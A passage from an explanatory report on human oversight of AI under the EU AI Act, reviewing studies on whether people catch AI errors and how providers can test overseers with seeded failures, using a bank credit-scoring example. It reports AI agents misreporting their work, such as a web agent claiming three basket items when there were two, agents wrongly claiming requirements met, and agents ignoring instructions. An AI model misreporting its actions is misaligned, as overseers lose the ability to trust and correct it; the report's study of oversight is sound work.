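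*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, which summarises the study, offers an explanation. The algorithm had miscalculated inputs about families' previous contact with child welfare services, but the staff could look up the correct information in their own data systems. They also used their experience and outside information to take up some cases with low scores.

These were real decisions by people who knew the work, so the result is more relevant to a bank than most laboratory experiments are. But staff who follow wrong scores less often than correct ones may still follow many wrong scores. The result also depends on staff having access to the correct information. In the credit example, it suggests that a loan officer could spot a misread income if she has the payslip. It gives no reason to expect her to question the engineer's excellent score, because the file doesn't mention the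 two payments the engineer missed abroad.

### Silent defects in computer code

Newer studies mostly concern AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks in several steps with little human involvement. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python programming to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks. In two others, its code failed an automatic check, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, the code passed the check but contained a silent defect, which broke a written requirement or caused an error in an unusual case. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions.

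Participants readily identified the faults that the check exposed, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%) with usable results.

In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it at once, because the total should be zero. The researchers traced how far participants got with each silent defect:

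| What the participant did | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory check | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a specific problem, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced a result that exposed the defect, but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect after a targeted check | 26 |
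| Fixed the defect by inspecting and editing the code by hand | 2 |

In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never tested for any specific problem. Participants recognised the defect in 30 of the 35 cases where they had a result that exposed it. The hardest part was deciding what to look for. For example, a loan officer makes a general check by rereading an application to see whether it "looks right", and a targeted check by comparing the stated income with the payslip. The provider can help by naming targeted checks in the instructions for use.

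The 39% should not be treated as a typical detection rate. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the refund task but only 8% in another, so the average depends on which tasks were chosen. The exercises were also short, with little at stake, and one participant said they would have checked more carefully if the task had been important. On the other hand, four of the six pieces of code were faulty, while the bank's scoring system misjudges about one applicant in twelve, and people who see far fewer errors may well be less alert.

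### Confidence and other poor signs of detection

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. They gave a 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases in which they had failed to fix a silent defect. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had succeeded.

Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had performed. Participants then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%, but their average confidence on these tasks barely changed (4.17 before, 4.09 after). Part of the improvement may have come from practice, and one participant began to suspect a trap in the questions. The bank's loan officers would rarely get such quick feedback.

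Ratings of thoroughness were a little more informative. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and ten of them said they had been more thorough on the one they fixed. But people who generally gave themselves high ratings did not check more than others. So a supervisor could learn something from an officer saying she was less careful than usual, but not from comparing her rating with a colleague's.

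Activity was also misleading as a sign of success. Participants spent 62% of the time without typing when they fixed a silent defect, compared with 43% when they missed it, and may have been reading or thinking. A bank that measured its officers' diligence by counting clicks could therefore reward the wrong behaviour. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably indicate success either.

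Participants who knew more about programming fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no measurable effect. If the same holds in lending, a bank should choose overseers who know how to judge a loan application, even if they have rarely used AI.

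### When an agent shows its work

Code is hard to read. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people detect failures better when the tasks are everyday ones and they have a clear record of what the agent did. It reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The agent browsed the web through an interface called Magentic-UI, which lists every step and keeps screenshots.

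In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once. One was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. The most common problem, which occurred six times, was that the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. In another task, the agent ordered a pizza and reported that it had added three items to the basket. The basket contained only two, but the participant believed the report.

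The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the steps, 52% with a text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the ranking is tentative. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's steps seemed sensible, but an agent can still make mistakes when it carries out a sensible plan.

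The researchers then built a new interface around the list of requirements and assumptions. It marked each requirement with a green tick if the agent had met it, a red cross if the agent had failed to meet it, and a question mark if the result was unknown. Each item linked to the relevant step and screenshot. In the third study, every participant judged four answers with the ordinary record and four with the new interface. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants had about five minutes per answer.

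| Measure | Ordinary record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when participants recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they recognised a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

With the new interface, participants made 37 correct judgements out of 48 instead of 35. The averages in the paper imply that they recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The two extra correct judgements came from no longer rejecting right answers, so the new interface did not help participants find any more errors.

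The new interface may have helped participants find errors faster, but the 95% confidence interval for that effect includes no change. The increase in their confidence is more worrying because, with the new interface, they were more confident about the errors they missed than about those they found.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed to this. The researchers had prepared the ticks by hand from the agent's account, so the interface showed a tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement. The list of assumptions was more promising. Participants liked it, and in the second study some had used it to find errors. For the engineer, such a list could include "no missed payments abroad (not checked)".

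### How developers check agents at work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents in their jobs, most of them with at least seven years of programming experience. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They mostly reviewed the result and had developed four shortcuts for doing so:

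- They read the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- They treated code that passed its tests as correct.
- They skimmed the code or the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject themselves.

One developer released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line and thought the code "looked legit". Another developer gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when their reports agreed. Such agreement is good evidence that the reports are correct only if the two agents tend to make different mistakes.

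Developers did check code more carefully when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line that other people would depend on, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as a necessary way to adapt when there is more output than anyone can read, and this view has some merit.

Interviews cannot measure how many errors went unnoticed. Twelve of the developers worked for the same company as the researchers, and the interviews took place in July and August 2025, when agents were less capable. But the experiments show how two of the shortcuts fail. Every silent defect in the coding study passed the automatic check, and people who judged the web agent by its plan accepted wrong answers.

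### Failures that no single case reveals

All of these studies concern failures in one case or one task. None tested whether a person would notice, for example, that the approval rate for applicants under 25 had fallen from 50% to 40%.

The Michigan nurses who complained about the sepsis alerts did notice a change across many patients. But every extra alert interrupted them, whereas nothing would interrupt the bank's loan officers if the system approved four young applicants in ten instead of five. In Bansal and colleagues' game, people were slow to learn Marvin's pattern of errors even with immediate feedback. Providers should therefore not count on overseers to notice a system-level failure while they review individual cases.

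### Why people miss failures

Rare failures give people little reason to keep checking. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment described examining an AI's work at first, then leaving it alone once it seemed to do a good job. The experiment gives some support for this. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct piece of code came in between. The second result comes from just six people, and overall, participants did about equally well before and after a visible failure. It would still be unwise to assume that one alarming incident will keep the bank's staff alert for months.

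People who rely on AI also lose practice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) builds on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more a machine does, the fewer chances its operator has to maintain the skills needed when it fails. A loan officer who has followed an AI system's scores for three years may find it harder to assess an application without them.

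Independent information explains much of the difference between the hotline and the web agent. The hotline's staff could compare the score with records that the algorithm had not produced. The person who ordered the pizza relied on the agent's own report, although they could have checked the basket. Some coding participants asked the agent to check its own code or write the tests. This can work if the person understands what the tests cover, but otherwise the check may contain the same error it is meant to find.

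Failures are also harder to detect when outputs are plausible, because overseers can't tell which ones to check. An unsound score of 94% for the engineer looks the same as a sound one. Mitchell and colleagues also point to anchoring, which makes people more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. The bank's expert reviewers avoid this by deciding before they see the AI's decision.

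Time pressure makes these problems worse. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the code, so the figures do not prove that slower work leads to better detection. But people in the earlier interviews said they check less when they are in a hurry. Agents that keep asking for permission can also lead users to stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue.

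### What a transparent model would change

Most of the causes of these failures would remain even if everyone could see how the system worked. Although the model that produced the code was opaque, the coding participants could read every line of the program and compare it with the written requirements. They still failed to fix 61% of the silent defects.

Similarly, any loan officer could check the arithmetic in the credit formula used earlier for the engineer, but that would not give them the foreign credit file.

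Opacity does cause some problems of its own. Anyone who reads the formula can see, before the system is used, that a missed payment lowers the score and that a zero therefore counts as a clean record. With an opaque model, the provider has to discover such behaviour through tests, and may never think of the right test. People can find a learned shortcut, such as treating a particular postcode as a sign of default, by reading a simple formula but not by reading the millions of numbers in a large neural network.

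An opaque model's explanations can also be wrong. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues estimated that an agent was wrong about its reasons 10% of the time, while sounding very confident. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues note that extensive earlier research found that explanations often don't improve either people's understanding of an AI or their decisions.

A transparent model would therefore probably help the provider's engineers more than the loan officer. Engineers have time to study the formula before release and can turn what they find into rules and warnings. The loan officer would still face rare errors, missing information and a queue of applicants.

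### Whether oversight rules do harm

Critics object that a rule requiring human oversight can make a flawed system look acceptable. Once a person signs off on the decisions, the bank can claim the decisions are under control, whether or not that person catches any errors. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, call this the illusion of control and warn that documents and inspection records can become "oversight theatre", which satisfies a regulator without changing what the system does. Mitchell and colleagues, citing Ben Green among others, add that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but include little on whether they realistically can.

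The coding study supports the criticism. Participants did more than the compulsory check for 65 of the 71 silent defects, yet most of the defects remained. An auditor who looked only at the activity log would have seen diligent oversight. The hotline study is evidence against the criticism, because staff resisted wrong scores when they had the means to recognise them. The criticism therefore applies most strongly to organisations that document reviews without measuring whether the reviews catch errors. It is a weaker reason to abandon oversight, since without the hotline's staff, nobody would have resisted those scores.

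Another objection is that overseers take the blame for failures they had no real chance of catching. Dissanayake and colleagues describe how a person may keep formal responsibility for work without the understanding needed to judge it. High confidence makes the overseer's position worse. If a loan officer approved the engineer's loan and recorded that she was sure, she would look careless after a default, even though the software had hidden the gap from her.

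Sterz and colleagues' conditions offer a partial defence, because someone who could not have known about a failure is not morally responsible for it. Baum and colleagues go further by separating the duty to explain from blame. In their account, a person who puts an agent to work owes others an explanation for any harm it causes within the area she was supposed to protect, even if she did nothing wrong. If the agent ignored reasonable instructions because of a technical fault, the provider must answer for that.

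This division is morally sensible, but it would not stop a bank from disciplining its loan officer, and neither would the Act's fines for providers and deployers. The bank could protect her better by recording what her screen showed and how much time she had, so that an investigation could establish whether she could have noticed the fault.

### Adding more reviewers

One reply to the critics is to improve the institution instead of relying on one alert individual, as in the layered oversight that Baum and Laux propose. The experiments support this idea only if overseers in different layers can see different things.

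Suppose two people had independently reviewed each of the easiest and hardest tasks in the coding study. One reviewer fixes the easy defect 75% of the time and the hard one 8% of the time, an average of about 42%. With two reviewers, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.75)² ≈ 94% for the easy defect

1 − (1 − 0.08)² ≈ 15% for the hard defect

With a second reviewer, the average chance of finding a defect rises to about 55%. It would have risen to 66% if both defects had been equally hard to find, with a 42% chance for each reviewer. The gain is smaller because the second reviewer mostly finds what the first would probably have found anyway, and both usually miss the hard defect. A bank would gain more from an analyst who requests foreign credit files, or a supervisor who sees approval rates by age, than from a second loan officer who sees the same screen.

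### Better working conditions for overseers

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to treat the needs of overseers as seriously as the abilities of the agent. They recommend interfaces that slow people down at important moments and help them regain an overview. Organisations should train staff to recognise fatigue, rotate them between tasks and let them practise their skills. For the bank, this might mean having each loan officer decide a few applications a day without seeing the score, as the control group described earlier already requires.

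The position paper argues for these measures without testing them. The coding study gives some indirect support, since people who knew more about programming found more defects, and the group's success rate rose after feedback. But the new interface for the web agent, which was also carefully designed to help people, made them more confident without helping them recognise more wrong answers. Lessons on an AI's weaknesses also had mixed results. A provider should therefore judge each measure by the number of failures people find, because measuring speed or satisfaction would not have revealed the problem with the new interface.

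### Planning oversight before an agent starts

Baum and colleagues argue that reacting to an agent's actions is no longer enough. An agent is of little use if a person has to approve every step, but a person who reviews only the overall results may see harm too late. They propose "anticipatory oversight", in which a person writes down the agent's purposes, the limits on what it may do, the values it should respect and the situations in which it must hand control back. After the agent has worked for a while, she examines its record and revises these instructions.

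Baum and colleagues' main example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. The agent may have a good reason for declining each meeting, such as a full calendar. Over a week, however, the refusals fall disproportionately on students who need supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The research leader would object to this pattern but couldn't see it in any single refusal. Baum and colleagues suggest that, for agents, "unexpected performance" in Article 14(4)(a) should include patterns across many actions. This reading fits the wording well, since the provision covers the system's operation as a whole.

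The interviews suggest that the approach is practical. The developers already wrote instructions for their agents, listed things an agent must never delete and agreed on a plan before work began. But they said agents sometimes ignored instructions, and several assumed, without checking, that an agent had followed its plan. Written instructions could encourage the same false confidence as green ticks.

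Another limit is that conditions for handing back control work only for problems that someone foresaw and the software can recognise. A silent failure meets none of these conditions. The person would have to find it afterwards in the agent's record, and people found that kind of review hard in the studies of the web agent. Baum and colleagues offer a philosophical account and report no experiment. They accept that if nobody can yet build a high-risk agent that follows such instructions and keeps a readable record, organisations should wait before using one.

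The Act does not define agents or give them separate rules. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent's legal category depends on what it does. An agent that assesses creditworthiness is high-risk, but writing code does not by itself make an agent high-risk. As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour changes in ways that nobody can trace. They advise providers to begin with a complete list of the agent's external actions, the data it uses, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. Overseers could use the same list to decide which of the agent's claims to verify themselves.

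## Testing overseers with seeded failures

To test before release whether overseers detect failures, a provider can place known errors, called seeded failures, among real or realistic cases. Because the provider knows where the errors are, it can score the overseers the same day instead of waiting 12 months for repayment outcomes. Article 14(4)(a) requires providers to enable detection rather than guarantee it, so the test has to show that people similar to the real overseers, using the tools that come with the system, find enough of the failures that matter.

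### Choosing the failures

The provider can take its list of failures from the risk assessment that Article 9 requires. It then decides how to imitate each failure and which response counts as a hit:

| Failure | How to seed it | What counts as a hit |
|---|---|---|
| The system reads an annual income as monthly | Change the income in the application but leave the payslip as it is | The loan officer corrects the income and runs the score again |
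| A foreign credit file is missing | Use an applicant who missed payments abroad, and leave that field blank | She asks for the foreign file before deciding |
| The system wrongly refuses a thin-file applicant | Use a past borrower who repaid but whom the system would refuse | She reads the bank statements and decides for herself |
| Approvals of under-25s fall from 50% to 40% | Replay three months of figures on the supervisor's screen, and lower the rate from a chosen day | He reports the fall and opens the refused files |

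The provider should report the results for each type separately, because an average depends heavily on the mix of easy and hard failures.

A bank should also seed both wrong approvals and wrong refusals. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* reports an experiment in which education experts reviewed student work that came with a deliberately wrong score. The score was either too harsh or too lenient, and its label attributed it to either a person or an AI. When the score was too harsh, the experts' revised marks were 22% further from the objective rating if the label named an AI than if it named a person. When the score was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. A bank that seeded only wrong approvals might therefore learn little about how its staff handle wrong refusals.

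The ordinary cases need checking too. The scoring system misjudges about 8% of applicants, so 270 randomly chosen files would include about 22 wrong decisions that nobody had planted. If an overseer flagged one of them, the provider would record a false alarm even though she was right. The provider should therefore draw the ordinary cases from past borrowers whose outcomes are known, and have an expert check their files before the test.

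### Running the test

The participants should have the same job, training and time per file as the real overseers. A provider with twenty client banks could borrow a few loan officers from each. The provider's own engineers would be poor substitutes because they know where the system tends to fail.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues show how to test for a failure that develops over time. They asked 48 participants to classify 40 heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI, and told them it had been 96% accurate in validation. The researchers then lowered its accuracy over four blocks of ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, 50% and 0%. Afterwards, only six participants mentioned the decline without a prompt, while 18 did when asked directly about changes. A provider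 should count only unprompted reports, because nobody at the bank will regularly ask the supervisor whether the system has got worse.

The study also has weaknesses that a provider can avoid. Eighteen of the participants were final-year medical students. In the last block, the researchers both lowered the accuracy and mismatched the sound and the picture, so they cannot tell which change affected participants more. A provider should introduce one fault at a time.

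To find out whether its monitoring tools help, the provider can have each overseer review half of the cases with the tools and half without. The two halves should contain different cases of similar difficulty, and half of the overseers should start with the tools. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* describes two online experiments that similarly compared ways of presenting information to people checking an AI's work.

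Such comparisons need many failures. If overseers find 18 of 30 seeded failures with the tools and 12 of 30 without them, the tools seem to raise the detection rate by 20 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to +45. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 40% to 60%, the provider needs about 97 seeded failures in each condition. It can show the same failure to several people, but 100 answers from ten people who each review the same ten failures contain less information than answers to 100 different failures.

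For each case, the software should record whether the overseer flagged it, how long she took and what she did next. In the replay of the supervisor's screen, the time to detection is the number of simulated days between the change and his report. The action matters because a loan officer may notice a misread income and still approve the loan. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They distinguish three increasingly demanding ways to do this: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and correcting those errors while relying on it when it is right. Because the third requires overseers to accept correct outputs, the provider has to count false alarms as well as hits.

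### Sensitivity and response bias

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that effective oversight depends on reliable error detection, and propose studying it with signal detection theory. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well people can tell errors from sound outputs, from response bias, which is how readily they report an error when they see some evidence of one.

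Suppose that an overseer reviews 300 cases, 30 of which contain a seeded failure:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded failures | 18 (hits) | 12 (misses) | 30 |
| Sound cases | 27 (false alarms) | 243 | 270 |

Her hit rate is 18/30, or 60%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 42% to 75%. Her false-alarm rate is 27/270, or 10%. The usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = 0.25 − (−1.28) ≈ 1.53

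Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0. The formula assumes that the apparent evidence for an error follows a bell curve for sound cases and another for failures, and that the two curves are equally wide. The distance between their peaks is d′. Someone who cannot tell failures from sound cases has a d′ of 0, and someone with 93% hits and 7% false alarms has a d′ of about 3.

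A second formula measures response bias:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] = −½ × (0.25 − 1.28) ≈ 0.51

A positive c means she is reluctant to flag cases. A colleague with 78% hits and 22% false alarms would have almost the same d′ (1.54) but a c of 0. He recognises failures about as well as she does but flags more cases. The bank could get more hits from her by asking her to flag cases on weaker evidence, but she would also raise more false alarms. Another colleague with 60% hits and 30% false alarms would have a d′ of only 0.78, so he needs better information or training.

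The share of correct answers would be a misleading score. The overseer in the example judged 261 of 300 cases correctly, or 87%, but someone who flagged nothing would have scored 90%. According to OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, simple accuracy often fails to separate sensitivity from bias. The provider should report both sensitivity and bias when it compares results with and without its tools. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes how an AI's recommendation can change how much evidence an analyst requires, which may not show in overall performance.

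Anyone comparing these results with published figures should check how the terms are defined. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), for example, a "hit" means that a person accepted correct advice from an AI, whereas here it means that the overseer flagged a failure.

Langer and colleagues extend the approach to unfair outputs, but point out that someone first has to choose a standard of fairness. Suppose approvals of under-25s fall because young applicants now have more debt. The fall breaks a standard of equal approval rates, but not one of equal treatment for people with the same finances. Unless the provider chooses a standard before the test, it cannot tell whether an overseer's flagging the fall is a hit or a false alarm.

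### Why the test overstates detection

In the example, one case in ten was a failure. Suppose only one application in 100 in the bank's daily work contains a fault an overseer could find. If the overseer still caught the same share of faulty applications and wrongly flagged the same share of sound ones, the share of her flags that are right would fall from 40% to about 6%. A detector's alerts are also less often right when unusual applications are rare.

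Her rates would probably change, because someone who rarely meets a failure has good reason to demand stronger evidence before flagging one. When the share of failures drops from 10% to 1%, the odds against a case being a failure rise from 9:1 to 99:1. If she adjusted fully to the new odds and weighed misses and false alarms as before, she would require evidence 11 times as strong. With the same d′ of 1.53, her hit rate would fall from 60% to about 10%, and her false-alarm rate to 0.2%. If her threshold moved half as far, she would find only 30% of the failures.

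These are calculations, and real overseers may adjust less, but their sensitivity may also decline. Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone*, point to research in which people failed to detect errors in highly reliable systems because they became complacent and less vigilant. Test participants also know that someone is interested in errors, so they may be more vigilant than they would be in ordinary work.

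The provider can use a short test with 10% failures to measure sensitivity, and a longer one with 1% to see how overseers behave when failures are rare. The longer test needs 3,000 cases to include 30 failures. At two minutes per case, that takes 100 hours, or five hours each for 20 overseers. Each overseer would see only one or two failures, so the result would measure the group's performance but not any individual's. A provider that cannot run the longer test should at least describe the 60% from the short test as optimistic.

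### Setting the pass mark

The provider should set the pass mark before anyone takes the test, based on the harm a miss would do. In a pharmacy, for example, a high hit rate justifies many false alarms. According to *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, a false alarm there may cause a minor disruption, but a miss could mean that a patient receives the wrong pills.

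Suppose that five of the bank's 1,000 daily applications contain a misread income, and that the provider considers at most one undetected case a day acceptable. Overseers then have to find at least four of the five, or 80%. Staffing limits how many false alarms are acceptable, since even a 5% false alarm rate would add more than eight hours of checking a day.

The provider must also decide how sure it wants to be. If the lower end of the 95% interval has to be at least 80%, an overseer must find at least 29 of 30 seeded failures, or 88 of 100. The overseer in the example found 18 of 30, so she would clearly fail, since even the upper end of her interval is 75%.

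Schlicker and colleagues suggest two other criteria, which apply to decisions as a whole. Oversight might count as successful if people and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or if they do no worse than people without it. When the AI was 90% accurate, participants using it were right only 81% of the time, so they failed the first criterion. As the AI became less accurate, they did better than it did but worse than people working without it, so they met only the first. A provider could easily meet one criterion and fail the other, so it should state in advance which one applies and why.

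### Checklists and experiments

A provider could also try to use a checklist to show compliance. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare checklists with empirical testing. A typical item on their sample checklist is that the overseer has received adequate training on the system's capacities and limitations. An auditor can check this in minutes, but trained overseers might still miss most failures. In an empirical test, overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether they find its errors and respond correctly.

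Experiments are expensive and require people who know how to run and interpret user studies. The results may not carry over to another context, and it is unclear how often to repeat them. Langer, Lazar and Baum therefore suggest combining experiments with checklists, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear result. But a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong, because "adequate training" is easy to tick. It would be better to use the checklist to decide whether a system is ready for testing, and the experiment to decide whether it passes. Langer, Lazar and Baum also warn that without concrete standards, almost any form of oversight could count as compliant, especially if auditors accept justifications written afterwards, which is another reason to set the pass mark early.

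Some proposed checks could be done either with a checklist or by testing people. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists methods for verifying human oversight, such as confirming that an operator can take control at any time and assessing whether operators are able to supervise the system. An assessor can confirm the first by pressing a button, but the second calls for a test with people. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) takes "effective" oversight to mean human involvement with a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, which a completed checklist cannot demonstrate.

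Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, offer something more demanding than a simple checklist. Researchers and staff at Intesa Sanpaolo, an Italian bank, turned Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into 94 checklist items with 488 guiding questions for hiring systems. Six of the questions concern point (a), and they fit credit scoring almost unchanged:

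- Have overseers received documentation or training that covers the system's purpose and how to recognise unsuitable inputs or conditions?
- How much do they need to know about AI?
- Which anomalies, dysfunctions or unexpected results must reach them?
- How do they learn of these?
- What corrections follow an anomaly or a failed test?
- How often does monitoring take place, and how does that frequency ensure timely and accurate detection?

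A provider can't answer most of these questions with just a yes. The third requires a list of failures, which is also the starting point for a seeded test, and the last requires a reason for the chosen frequency. A provider that reviews 20 files a week would have to admit that it takes 28 weeks to detect a small fall in accuracy. But none of the six covers the share of failures that overseers find. The toolkit's questions on Article 13 come closer, since they cover how the provider verifies that users interpret outputs correctly and mention simulated misuse as one form of test. Punzi and colleagues leave empirical evaluation of the toolkit to future work, so nobody yet knows whether providers who use it build better oversight. A provider could add a seventh question about hit and false-alarm rates for each type of failure.

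### Forced errors, and why not to seed live decisions

AESIA's proposed "forced error" mode is close to a seeded test. The provider would build a function that deliberately makes the system produce some wrong outputs, and describe it in the manuals. The deployer would use it before the system goes into operation and again when training staff, then analyse the staff's responses. In one example, the system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose for a patient with abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to notice, mark the dose as wrong and enter the correct one. In another, the system suggests an amount of financial aid that doesn't fit a family's income and needs.

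AESIA intends the mode to counter over-reliance under point (b), but it could also generate the cases for a test under point (a). The test would need a set number of errors and a criterion for passing, neither of which AESIA specifies. It would also need correct outputs to measure false alarms, because AESIA's examples contain only wrong ones. The examples also concern single cases, so they leave out failures that appear only across many cases, like the fall in approvals of under-25s.

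The provider should allow the mode to run only in test environments, because AESIA warns that it could cause a real error in live operation. If the bank planted ten wrong scores a day among real loan applications and overseers found 60% of them, it would knowingly make four wrong decisions a day. Applicants whose wrong scores were found might still have to wait longer. The Act has rules for testing in real-world conditions before release. It defines informed consent as a voluntary decision by someone who knows what the test involves, so applicants whose scores the bank secretly falsified would not have given it.

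A bank that wants to test its staff during ordinary work can put invented applications in the queue instead, though this goes beyond AESIA's proposal. The software must stop an invented application before it triggers a payment or a query to a credit agency. It must also keep invented cases out of the approval rates and drift statistics, since ten of them a day could distort the figures for a small group. The bank should tell its loan officers that such cases exist, but not when they will appear. Staff who discover the practice on their own may stop trusting the software or start treating strange applications as fakes.

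### Who checks the result

For most of the uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself under Article 43. The provider in the credit example would therefore choose the failures, recruit the overseers, set the pass mark and judge the result. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, and AI in products such as medical devices follows the assessment procedure for those products.

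It can make this arrangement more credible by writing a dated plan before the test and letting someone outside the development team choose the seeded cases. Schlicker and colleagues did something similar when they registered their study publicly before they carried it out. A client bank can then repeat part of the test with its own staff. Whoever assesses the result, whether an internal auditor or an authority that later requests the documentation, should look for:

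- a pass mark that predates the results and follows from the risk assessment
- participants who resemble the real overseers in skill and workload
- hits, false alarms, times and actions for each type of failure, with intervals
- the results of any earlier attempts, including failed ones

The last item matters because a provider that repeats a test often enough may eventually pass by luck.

Many providers build on another company's model and know little about how it works. Punzi and colleagues note that these providers remain legally responsible for the conformity assessment, although the Act gives them only high-level information about the model. This lack of detail makes many of the toolkit's questions hard to answer. Providers can still run a seeded test, because they can alter the inputs and outputs without access to the model's internals.

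### Retesting, and what to do if overseers fail

An update can create new errors in cases where overseers have learned to trust the system, so an old test result may no longer apply. The Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which AGORA's copy defines as a change that was not foreseen in the initial assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The toolkit lists replacing the underlying language model with a new version as a possible example. After a modification, it suggests bias audits, robustness tests and accuracy benchmarks, which test the system but not its overseers.

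The provider should add a short test of overseers to that list. The test could include seeded errors of the new kinds described in the update note, along with some old ones to check whether overseers still find them. The provider should also retest overseers when the screen or the alert threshold changes, even if the model doesn't. Each test needs new files, because overseers may remember the old ones.

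If overseers fail the test, the provider can use the results for each type of failure to decide what to fix first. Suppose they miss most misread incomes and have a low d′ for this type. The provider could display the payslip next to the income field, then test again with the same pass mark. If overseers still miss too many, the provider could add an automatic safeguard that compares the payslip figure with the income field and, if they differ, blocks the application until someone resolves the difference.

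If neither works, the provider can narrow the system's intended purpose. For example, if loan officers don't ask for foreign credit files even when warned to, the provider can exclude applicants without a domestic file and have the software send them to a manual process. If dangerous failures remain that neither people nor software can catch, the provider should not release the system.
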